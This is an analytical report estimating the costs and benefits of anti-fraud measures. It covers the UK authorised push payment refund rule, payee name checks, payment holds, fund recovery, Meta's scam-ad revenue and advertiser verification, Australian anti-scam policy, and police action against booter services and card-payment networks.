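The rule cost firms an extra £44m to £56m a year, including £31m to £42m for fraud detection and prevention. The rest went on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. The estimate is scaled up from the answers of 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the rule's costs from what they would have spent anyway.

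Subtracting these costs from the £73m leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m. Two costs and benefits that the calculation omits are large enough to change it:

- Before the rule began, the regulator had expected delays and inconvenience to cost customers £6m to £25m a year. Subtracting that gives a range from a loss of £8m to a gain of £23m.
- The evaluation estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year. At the Home Office's average of £1,248 for distress, lost work and health care, that adds about £43m to the benefits. The average covers all fraud against individuals, so the figure for APP fraud may differ.

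Readers who treat stolen money as a transfer would compare that £43m with the costs of £44m to £56m and find that the rule makes a small net loss.

### The other £73m

Frontier Economics also estimates that consumers gained £73m a year, made up of £39m in extra refunds and £34m in avoided losses that victims would otherwise have borne themselves. The £73m fall in losses is a different quantity.

The £39m is a transfer from banks to victims, so it doesn't reduce the social cost. The £34m is already part of the fall in losses, since banks used to refund 54% of the money and victims bore the other 46%. Adding the two to get £73m would therefore count some of the benefit twice and treat refunds as new wealth.

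The consumer figure is also slightly too high. The £39m comes from applying the higher refund rate to the 2023 level of fraud, so it includes refunds for scams that were no longer happening. Victims' unrefunded losses fell from about £160m a year (46% of about £348m) to £96m (35% of £275m), a gain to them of about £64m.

Published refund rates differ because they leave out different claims:

| Refund rate | What it measures |
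|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed APP losses, including many outside the rule |
| 88% | Money lost in claims that qualify at least in part, over the rule's first 18 months |
| 97% | Claims within the rule's scope |

The 65% comes from Frontier Economics, the 88% from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and the 97% from the regulator's statement welcoming the evaluation. Only the 65% can be compared with a figure from before the rule, 54%. The rate at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently.

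### What would have happened without the rule

The £73m estimate assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level. Frontier Economics calls this conservative because online payments and criminals' use of AI were both growing. But the earlier trend is less clear. UK Finance reports that individuals' APP losses fell by 8% in 2023 and rose by 6% in 2024, most of which came before the rule.

The table shows how much the answer depends on this trend. It applies each trend to the 2023 level of about £348m, over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods.

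| Yearly trend without the rule | Losses avoided per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Falling by 8% | £29m | −£27m to −£15m |
| Flat, as in the evaluation | £73m | £17m to £29m |
| Rising by 8% | £119m | £63m to £75m |

The rule would just break even if losses would have fallen by 3% to 5% a year without it. The Payment Systems Regulator says losses fell by £73m "due to the policy", a stronger claim than the evaluation's finding that the rule was at least partly responsible.

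### Fraud outside the rule

Criminals can avoid the new checks by asking for payments that the rule doesn't cover. Individuals' losses from APP payments to foreign accounts were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21m to £60m by 2025. If the rule caused the whole £39m increase, the net benefit would become a loss of £10m to £22m.

Frontier Economics weighed this against an estimated £18m a year of avoided losses from scams that victims had not yet reported, assuming these scams fell by the same proportion as the others. With both adjustments, the net benefit is between −£4m and £8m. If only half of the growth in foreign payments was displacement, the net benefit is about £16m to £28m.

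Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew more, from about £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025. They are weaker evidence of displacement because they were already growing in 2023 and have fallen slightly since the rule took effect. Many firms also include them in their APP figures, so subtracting them from the £73m would count them twice.

Losses from unauthorized fraud, to which criminals could also have moved, barely changed, from £709m in 2023 to £703m in 2025. The £73m needs no adjustment for movement between British banks because it covers the whole market.

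### Did refunds make customers careless?

Insurance can make people take less care, an effect economists call moral hazard. Frontier Economics looked for it in several places and found little:

- Firms rejected 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough.
- The share of claims from repeat victims was rising, but the rise began before the rule and did not speed up.
- Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam. Suspected cases rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the rise came entirely from one group of medium and large firms that had not joined the old code.

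Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and those who didn't are unlikely to have become careless because of it. The rejection figures may understate carelessness, however, because firms say it is hard to prove.

If refunds make customers careless, the effect would probably appear first in small purchases, where people have least reason to check the seller. Purchase scam payments have risen by more than 10% since the rule began, and payments in advance-fee scams are about two and a half times as common. But criminals who split payments to avoid banks' checks would produce the same increase. Comparing firms could help separate the two explanations. Refund rates rose from 64% to 73% at members of the old code and from 16% to 35% at other firms, so if carelessness is the cause, small scams should have grown faster at the other firms.

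Refunds can also make customers more confident of being refunded in future. Among people whose bank had refunded them before, 53% were confident of getting their money back again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. This confidence will spread as more people claim, so behavior in the first year is a poor guide to later behavior.

### Why reported losses rose in 2025

UK Finance reported that authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4m. This rise can coexist with a 21% fall because the two figures date the same fraud differently. If a woman paid into a fake investment fund in March 2024, realized it was fake in June 2025 and got a decision from her bank in July, UK Finance would count her loss in 2025, although she paid before the reimbursement rule existed.

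Investment scams take longest to come to light. A claims company's records of 594 cases suggest an average of about 18 months, though people who hire such a company may not be typical. Investment scams account for £63m of the £92m rise in APP losses in 2025. Other APP losses rose by 9%.

That does not fully resolve the conflict. Frontier Economics left investment scams out of the UK Finance figures and still found claims, counted by claim date, 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Victims of a fake shop usually notice within weeks, so slow reporting can't explain much of that rise. UK Finance also says slow reporting alone does not account for it.

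A better explanation is that fraud fell when the rule began and then started to recover. By June 2025 there were 44,600 scam payments a month, more than at the 2023 peak, although many were small. Half-yearly losses point the same way:

| Half-year in which the bank closed the claim | APP losses |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | about £230m |
| Second half of 2024 | about £254m |
| First half of 2025 | £258m |
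| Second half of 2025 | about £319m |
| First half of 2026 | £316m |

The 2025 half-year figure comes from PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025) and the 2026 figure from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The other rows combine these with UK Finance's annual totals. Business Quarter reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, but nearly all of that rise had happened by the end of 2025. Investment scams account for about £26m of the £61m increase between the two halves of 2025, and the usual summer peak accounts for some of the rest.

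Refunds under the rule reached a record £72.6m in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Some of the growth occurred because the regulator's data exclude payments made before October 2024, so the early quarters included few scams that take a long time to discover.

Later data could change the evaluation's findings in either direction. Repeating the comparison for payments made between October 2024 and September 2025, after another year or more of reports, would show whether investment scams fell as other scams did. Some cases may still be missing, because the rule covers only claims made within 13 months and victims who discover the fraud later have less reason to report it. Extending the comparison to payments made in 2026 would show whether the fall lasted. If losses have returned to their 2023 level, the annual cost of £44m to £56m is worth paying only if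 fraud would otherwise have grown.

### Checking the payee's name

In a name check, the customer enters the payee's name and account number, and before the money leaves, the bank tells them whether the two match. This should stop a criminal who sends a supplier's invoice with a changed account number. It does little when the victim trusts the criminal, as in a romance scam, or believes a fake investment company is real, because the account may be in the name the victim expects.

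The largest UK banking groups introduced name checks from 2020, covering about 90% of payments, and the regulator extended them in 2023 and 2024 to about 99%. If the checks work, losses from scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine payee should have fallen relative to losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal. The figures below come from UK Finance's totals for each type of scam.

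| Year | Redirected payments | Payments to a dishonest payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £200m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m |

Losses from redirected payments have halved since 2021, while the other losses have grown by 46%. The timing is weaker evidence for name checks, since losses from redirected payments rose by 29% in the first year after the large banks began checking names. Other defenses also targeted the same scams. One bank's app began showing customers whether the bank was really calling them, which, together with new detection rules, helped cut the bank's reports of impersonation scams by more than 70%. Some criminals probably also moved from redirecting payments to selling fake investments, so not all of the gap between the columns is a benefit of name checks.

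The 2024 extension of name checks complicates the evaluation of the refund rule too, because both took effect in the same month. The firms that joined late were outside the largest banking groups, as were many of the firms where fraud fell most. Frontier Economics thinks most of the effect of name checks came before 2023, which is reasonable for the market overall but less certain for the late joiners.

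A better test would compare the Netherlands with the rest of the euro area. Dutch banks began checking names on domestic payments in 2017, while an EU law has required banks across the euro area to offer checks only since October 2025. Researchers could see whether redirected payments fell more in countries that were new to the checks than in the Netherlands. They would need to count payments to foreign accounts separately, because the EU law added checks for those in the Netherlands too.

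### Payment delays and account locks

Delaying a payment gives the bank time to call the customer and the customer time to think. The UK law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer took effect 23 days after the refund rule, so national figures can't separate their effects. One firm introduced payment holds together with machine-learning models, new warnings and monitoring of incoming money, and then lost about half what it had forecast. That result doesn't show how much the holds contributed or whether the forecast was right.

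The value of delaying payments depends on how well banks choose which ones to hold. The average scam payment over Faster Payments is about £750. If holding a scam payment stops it half the time, and holding an honest payment costs the customer £5 in time and trouble, delays pay for themselves when at least one held payment in 76 is a scam. Only about 90 Faster Payments in every million are scams, so a bank would have to hold payments that are roughly 150 times as likely to be scams as the average payment. This is feasible for a large transfer to a new payee but much harder for a £50 purchase. One firm described prevention of small, one-off scam payments as "almost non-existent".

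Criminals also adapt to delays based on payment size. Several firms told Frontier Economics that after they tightened controls on large payments, criminals asked victims for several smaller ones. The average number of payments per claim rose from 1.7 to 2 in July 2025.

Banks in Singapore let customers lock part of their savings so that the money can't be transferred out through online banking. Since 2025 the police there have also been able to order a bank to restrict the account of someone they believe is being scammed. The total amount customers have locked does not measure fraud prevented, because people who choose a lock are probably more cautious than average, and much of their money was never at risk. A bank could measure the effect by offering the lock prominently to a random half of its customers and comparing losses between the halves, including people who ignored the offer.

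### Freezing money after a report

A bank can still recover stolen money if the receiving account is frozen before the mule empties it. In the first year of the UK rule, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims and got at least some money back in 28% of cases. Comparable figures for earlier years don't exist, so nobody can tell whether charging the receiving bank improved recovery. Firms reported fewer new controls on moving money out of mule accounts than on sending or receiving payments.

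Qualifying claims came to roughly £280m in the year to March 2026, so raising the recovery rate from 16% to 26% would bring back about £28m more a year. That is close to the upper estimate of the net benefit of the whole refund rule.

The FBI's recovery team has a much higher success rate, freezing $679m in 2025, or 58% of the money at stake in its cases. But its 3,900 cases averaged about $300,000, compared with $39,000 for all cyber-enabled fraud complaints. A large bank transfer that a firm reports quickly is easier to freeze than a gift card or cryptocurrency payment that a victim reports a month later. The $679m is less than 4% of the $17.7bn that victims reported losing to cyber-enabled fraud.

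Selection alone could explain the difference between the British and American rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that banks recover 60% of the money when victims report within a day and 5% when they report later. If victims report 200 of 1,000 equal losses within a day, the overall recovery rate is 16%, but a team that takes only those 200 cases would have a rate of 60%. Giving the team the other 800 cases would not raise the recovery rate on those cases to 60%.

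The return on such a team is the money it freezes beyond what banks would have frozen without it, minus its cost. One way to measure this is to compare reports that arrive just before the team finishes work for the day with similar reports that arrive just after. The difference in money frozen would show what a faster response is worth and whether a night shift would recover more than it costs.

### How strong the evidence is

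The measures are in order of how well the evidence separates their effect from everything else that changed.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule with shared cost | Losses 21% lower in the first year, with the largest falls at the firms that had the most fraud | No control group, possible displacement, and rising claims since |
| Freezing funds | 16% of the money recovered in the UK, 58% in the FBI team's cases | Unknown how much banks would have frozen anyway, and the FBI's cases are unusual |
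| Name checks | UK losses from redirected payments halved after 2021 while other APP losses grew | Losses rose at first, and other defenses targeted the same scams |
| Payment delays | Individual firms' reports, with delays as one of several changes | UK law took effect in the same month as the refund rule |
| Account locks | Number of customers who use them and amounts locked | Cautious customers choose locks, so a fair comparison needs a randomized offer |

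## Returns to action by online platforms and telephone companies

A bank sees a fraud only when the victim is about to pay. By then, criminals have usually reached the victim through a social network, an online marketplace or a phone line. British banks record where each APP fraud began, based on what the victim tells them, and UK Finance publishes the results.

| Where the fraud began | Share of cases, 2022 | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of losses, 2022 | Share of losses, 2025 |
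|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Phone call or text | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

In 2025, the average fraud case that began with a call or text cost about 3.4 times as much as one that began online. Most online cases are fake sales of goods, while callers tend to pose as a bank or the police.

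The growth of the unknown category makes the trend hard to interpret. Excluding it, the online share of losses rose from 38% to 42%, and the phone share fell from 47% to 37%. Someone who clicks on an investment ad in March and talks to a "broker" by phone until June could also name either the ad or the calls as the start of the fraud.

Banks are the only British firms that have to refund victims, so their trade body has a reason to stress the role of other companies. But Meta's own staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

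### Scam ads in Meta's accounts

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of the year's revenue, or about $16bn, according to internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025. The banned goods include illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so not all of this revenue comes from fraud. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7bn a year.

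Scammers have to take more from victims than they pay for ads, or they would stop advertising. If Meta's staff classified the ads correctly, victims lost more than $7bn a year to these scams, and each dollar of scam advertising that Meta rejects saves victims more than a dollar. Meta loses that revenue and saves almost nothing, because it doesn't refund victims. Its staff expected fines of up to $1bn.

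Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charges suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads. Suppose, using invented figures, that each dollar of scam advertising costs victims $3, and that wrongly blocking an honest firm costs the firm and its customers 50 cents per dollar of ads. Society would then gain from blocking any advertiser with more than a 14% chance of being a scammer. Such a low threshold would shut out many honest firms, which is a good argument for checking suspects' identities before banning them.

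In the first half of 2025, managers told the team that vets suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135m. Revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake also counted toward this limit. Ads with clear signs of fraud bring in about $3.5bn in six months. The team could remove 4% of them within the limit if the space stayed empty, or 39% if the next bidder paid 90 cents for every dollar the scammer had offered.

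Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. This is plausible because Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult under a hard limit.

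Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But people stop reporting scams when nothing happens, and in 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

### What it would cost to verify every advertiser

Google began verifying all its advertisers' identities in 2020 and says it has now verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff considered doing the same, according to another Reuters article in the insurance magazine Carrier Management. They estimated that it would cost about $2bn and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would fail the check or not take it. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5bn, so that loss could reach $7.9bn.

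Much of that $7.9bn would not be a loss to society, since scammers pay for their ads with victims' money. Suppose half of it comes from honest advertisers, and each dollar they spend creates 25 cents of value beyond its cost. Society would then lose about $1bn.

The losses that verification could prevent are uncertain. Applying the one-third share from Meta's staff to Gallup's $68bn estimate of American scam losses gives $23bn. But that is a share of scams, not of dollars lost, and British cases that begin online cost about half as much as the average case, so $11bn may be a better estimate. The table's figures for society also include 62 cents of harm and case handling for each dollar taken.

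| | Meta | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities | $2bn | $2bn |
| Advertisers who drop out | up to $7.9bn | about $1bn |
| Total cost | up to $9.9bn | about $3bn |
| Share of American losses through Meta that verification must prevent to break even | 44% to 90%, if Meta refunded every victim | 8% to 17% |

The comparison sets the worldwide cost of verification against American losses alone, so the true break-even shares are lower. Meta does not refund victims, so on these figures verification would not be profitable for the company no matter how much fraud it prevented.

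### Compulsory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

In 2023, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and did too little to satisfy the regulators. In 2024, the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan.

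Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that stricter regulation cut scam investment ads by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. These results could both be right, because the ministry looked at only two types of ad, over a year in which Taiwan also introduced an AI system to scan Meta's ads and a website where citizens could report them. Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of verification alone. However, both organizations have an interest in the results, and none of these figures measures victims' losses.

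Paid ads are also only one way scammers reach people on Meta's platforms. Meta staff estimated that users see 15 billion scam ads a day and 22 billion unpaid scam attempts, such as fake marketplace listings and dating profiles. Ads make up 41% of that total. If they cause the same share of losses, a 29% cut in scam ads would prevent about 12% of losses through Meta. That reduction is within the range needed for society to break even, counting only American losses.

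The benefit to the world was smaller than the benefit to Taiwan. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta recouped much of the lost revenue this way, and its staff wrote that the harm would move too. Reuters does not report how much of the harm moved. Verifying advertisers in every country would prevent this shift, although criminals could still use unpaid posts, stolen accounts or other platforms.

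Meta has also cut scam ads without a verification law. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. On $18.4bn of revenue, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3bn a year. The episode is a useful before-and-after test of the team's extra effort.

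There is less evidence on Google's checks. Since 2021 Google has required firms that advertise financial services in Britain to show that the financial regulator has authorized them, a stricter test than proving identity. Meta's staff read fraudsters' forums and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. That suggests Google's checks hinder criminals, but it doesn't show how much money they save.

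Sharing information may be cheaper than verification. UK Finance worked with a major platform to see whether banks' intelligence would improve its ad screening, and detection of fraudulent ads rose by 30%. The value of this depends on how many fraudulent ads the platform was already catching. If it caught 40 in 100, the number it missed would fall from 60 to 48. If it caught 70, the number would fall from 30 to 9.

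### Text-message registries and call blocking

A business can send text messages under a name instead of a number. Criminals can send messages under a bank's name, and a phone may then show them in the same thread as the bank's genuine ones. A sender registry reserves each name for its owner. Singapore made registration compulsory in January 2023, and phones there label messages from unregistered names as likely scams. Britain has a voluntary registry run by an industry association. Australia had 71 names in a pilot registry at the end of 2025 and set 1 July 2026 as the start date for a compulsory one, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026).

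The Australian figures show the risk of crediting registries too quickly. Reports of scam texts to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, before registration became compulsory. Losses to text scams rose from A$14.0m to A$17.9m, partly because of a few large cases. A fair test of the registry would compare scam texts before and after July 2026. If the registry works, the number of texts that impersonate a brand should fall, but the number from ordinary numbers, such as fake job offers, should not.

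Australian phone companies must also block scam calls and texts. They blocked 493 million calls in 2025, but the value of blocking depends on how many would have succeeded. The median phone loss reported to Scamwatch was A$3,800. If one blocked call in 100,000 would have caused a loss of that size, blocking saved A$19m. If one in a million would have, it saved A$1.9m. Criminals can redial from another number, so many of the blocked calls were probably repeat attempts on the same people.

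In Australia, losses to phone scams fell by A$35m in 2025, while losses to scams that began online rose by A$28m. If the whole rise came from criminals who switched from calling, the switch offset 82% of the fall. The true share is probably lower, because online fraud was also growing in Britain, which suggests that some of the rise would have happened anyway.

The phone company TPG Telecom is testing chatbots that answer scam calls and keep the caller talking. The chatbots have used up a total of seven months of scammers' time. If each worker takes in roughly $350 per 12-hour day, that would have cost the gangs about $150,000. Once the callers are also chatbots, the tactic costs the gangs almost nothing, although TPG's chatbots would still collect information about the scams.

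### Removing fraudulent websites

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, measured how long fake bank websites stayed online. Half of the ordinary ones were gone within about 20 hours, but the average lifetime was about 62 hours because a minority lasted much longer. Moore and Clayton concluded that removal helps but is too slow to solve the problem. Their figures suggest that speeding up the slowest removals would reduce the total time fake sites are online far more than making the typical removal an hour faster. A site's later hours online may do less harm, though, because many victims click soon after the email arrives.

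In 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre sent more than 8,400 website addresses for removal, and 89.6% came down. It estimates that this avoided A$89.4m of losses, or about A$10,600 per address referred, based on the average loss reported for each address.

This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that a site that had already cost its victims A$10,600 would have taken the same amount again, and that the criminals did not put up a replacement. The A$89.4m equals 56% of all losses from online contact that people reported to Scamwatch that year, which is a large share to credit to one service.

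Later figures also give reason to doubt that removing scam websites reduces losses. In the first quarter of 2026 the National Anti-Scam Centre took down 5,834 scam websites, about three times the quarterly average for 2025 if the two counts are comparable. Reported losses to scams involving online contact were A$38.3m, only 3% below the 2025 quarterly average. Losses might have risen without the extra removals, so this doesn't prove that the removals failed.

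The center is building tools to assess more than 60,000 websites a month, which would allow a better test. When there is a queue, it could remove sites in random order and compare how much people later report losing to the sites removed first and to those removed last.

### Australia's fall in losses

Australia has used many of these measures at once. Its government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to collect reports, share them with companies and coordinate removals. Reported losses fell from A$3.1bn in 2022 to A$2.03bn in 2024, then rose to A$2.18bn in 2025. The Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud* emphasizes the 29.7% fall from the 2022 peak, but losses in 2025 were about 7% higher than in 2024.

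| Reported losses | Australia, all scams | UK, APP fraud | FBI, all online crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8bn | £583m | $6.9bn |
| 2022 | A$3.1bn | £485m | $10.3bn |
| 2023 | A$2.7bn | £460m | $12.5bn |
| 2024 | A$2.03bn | £484m | $16.6bn |
| 2025 | A$2.18bn | £576m | $20.9bn |
| Change since 2022 | −30% | +19% | +103% |
| Change since 2021 | +21% | −1% | about +200% |

Australia did far better than Britain when measured from 2022, but worse when measured from 2021. Australia's losses had jumped by about 70% in 2022, so some of the later fall would probably have happened anyway. Comparison with the FBI's figures favors Australia from either starting year, but the FBI's figures cover more types of crime, and easier reporting could explain part of their growth.

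The center can't be credited with the whole fall in losses since 2022, because losses were already lower in 2023 and it did not exist for the first half of that year. Phone companies had been blocking calls since 2020, and banks were adding their own checks. The best evidence that fraud really declined is a national victimization survey, which found that about 597,000 Australians experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, some 80,000 fewer than the year before. A drop in phishing accounted for about half of that decrease.

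The rise in 2025 is equally hard to interpret. Losses to investment, romance and remote-access scams all fell, while losses outside the five largest types rose from A$582m to A$872m. Part of the increase came from a simpler reporting form at the financial regulator and one case with many overseas victims. The banks' data exchange, the largest source, also stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total grew because more banks joined. In early 2026 losses reported to Scamwatch were 17% lower than a year earlier, but the center warned against reading too much into one quarter.

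It can more reasonably take credit for work that nobody else would have done, such as warning more than 5,000 Australians whose details were held by scammers at a Manila call center that police had raided. Texting a random half of them a few days before the rest would have shown how much money a warning saves.

### Laws that make platforms pay

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and can make platforms pay for them. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that the first sectors would be banks, telecommunications and key digital platforms. Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the regulator that will supervise the banks.

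Penalties can reach A$50m per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The national complaints body for financial services will also hear disputes about phone companies and platforms. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reported in October that the regulator was consulting on how to supervise this new role.

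The rules for dividing losses were still proposals in mid-2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000. Above that, companies that broke their obligations would normally share the loss equally. If a victim lost A$30,000 to a fake investment after a platform ran the ad and a bank ignored warning signs, the platform and the bank would each pay A$15,000.

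Under the Australian law, a platform would owe nothing if it had met its obligations. Government codes set minimum standards for each sector, and following the code is the main test of whether a company took reasonable steps. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to meet the code but less reason to do more. Under the British refund rule, a receiving bank pays half of the refund however good its controls are. The effect of the Australian law will depend largely on whether the final platform code requires checks as strict as Taiwan's.

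The law also leaves out email providers, dating apps, online marketplaces, app stores and gaming platforms, according to the consumer group CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply*. Shopping scams made up 43% of the Scamwatch reports that involved a loss in 2025, but only 3% of the money lost. Most of these scams would fall under the A$3,000 limit, so banks would probably refund many frauds that began on marketplaces with no duty to prevent them.

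Singapore's loss-sharing rules cover banks and phone companies but not platforms. US federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The European Parliament and EU governments agreed provisionally in November 2025 that a platform should compensate banks for refunds if it knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

Meta's staff calculated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3bn. If the cost reached that figure, each 1% cut in those losses would save Meta $93m, which would offset some of the revenue it loses by removing scam ads.

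## Returns to policing and to seizing criminal infrastructure

When a platform removes a scam ad or a phone company blocks a call, the criminals are still free to try again. Arresting them, or seizing the services they use, could stop many scams at once. Anderson and colleagues therefore concluded in 2012 that society should spend less on protection and much more on catching criminals. Their case rests on three premises:

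- A few groups cause much of the harm, so a few successful cases make a real difference.
- These groups depend on shared services that police can seize, such as networks of infected computers.
- Arrests and seizures have lasting effects, because other criminals don't quickly fill the gap.

The 2012 paper supports the first premise by arguing that inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers had persuaded some police forces that the problem was too diffuse to tackle. On the second, Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that countries were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals. The third premise is the weakest. According to the 2012 paper, criminals charged $130 to infect 1,000 American computers, so someone who lost a network of 20,000 could replace it for about $2,600.

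Two of the 2012 paper's authors also helped test the argument. Richard Clayton co-wrote two studies of police action against services that sell online attacks, and Stefan Savage co-wrote one on cutting criminal sellers off from card payments.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for around $20 a month to customers with little technical skill. Researchers run decoy computers that record many of the attacks, so they have weekly counts going back years. Such counts exist for hardly any type of fraud.

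*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used an interrupted time series covering June 2016 to April 2019. It modeled the trend and seasonal pattern in attacks, then matched periods when attacks fell well below that pattern to known events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to four sets of attack data around two later waves of seizures. The last column of the table below multiplies the size of each fall by its duration.

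| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a 19-year-old for offenses linked to a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of the largest booter, with arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in a botnet case, with other police action, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
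| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | about 6 weeks | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear fall | | About 0 |

Even the most successful action prevented only about four weeks' worth of attacks, or 7.5% of a year's total. It was also one of the cheapest, since the forum closed the section after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, though earlier arrests and leaks had helped lead to the closure.

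These figures probably overstate the effects. Collier and colleagues looked for drops first and then for events that could explain them, which makes a coincidental match more likely. Attacks did not detectably drop after two other sentencings in the same period, in April 2017 and March 2018. The December seizures also coincided with Christmas, when attacks sometimes fall anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. After the April 2018 seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably as revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

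The 2022 seizures show why the effects fade. Of the 48 booters seized, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a slightly different web address. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back. The returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, so the seizures hurt individual sellers. But the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures, and new small ones appeared. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that in some datasets attacks later exceeded their previous level.

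Advertising to potential customers may have been better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google ads warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets, a useful comparison group, kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the ads stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

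### Cutting criminal sellers off from card payments

A seller whose web address is seized can replace it in a few hours for a few dollars. Losing a bank account that accepts card payments does much more damage, because banks that serve risky merchants often hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months as security. A merchant who loses the account can forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1m, and spend weeks looking for another bank.

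*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied 40 networks that sold counterfeit software or unlicensed medicines, mostly through spam. Earlier work had found that three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods it examined. The researchers tried to place 676 orders over two years and recorded which bank received the money for each of the 429 that succeeded. Meanwhile, brand owners were making their own test purchases and complaining to the card companies, which told the banks to act. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

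| What happened after an account went out of use | Without a complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Researchers could not buy from the seller again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers leave their banks, but these sellers were barely more likely to stop taking orders than sellers who had lost an account for other reasons. The result was clearer for software, where the researchers could not buy again in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. One large software maker had pursued every seller and every new account, and by late 2011 one forum user wrote that all the software networks had closed.

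Persistence seems to have made the difference, though with only 16 cases the evidence is thin. Sellers may also have refused some orders because they had learned to spot undercover buyers. The surviving sellers' precautions hurt their business. After one pharmacy network began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its marketers reported that only about 10% of his orders went through. Other sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, or ran them through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products.

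A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars, so cutting off sellers' payments is cheap for defenders. But McCoy and colleagues didn't measure how much revenue the sellers lost, so the size of the return is unknown.

### What carries over to fraud

Booters and counterfeit sellers need customers to find them. Seizing their websites confuses customers, and some give up. Most fraudsters contact their victims themselves, so they lose much less when a website disappears. Fraud can also be far more profitable than selling attacks for $20 a month, which gives gangs more reason to rebuild.

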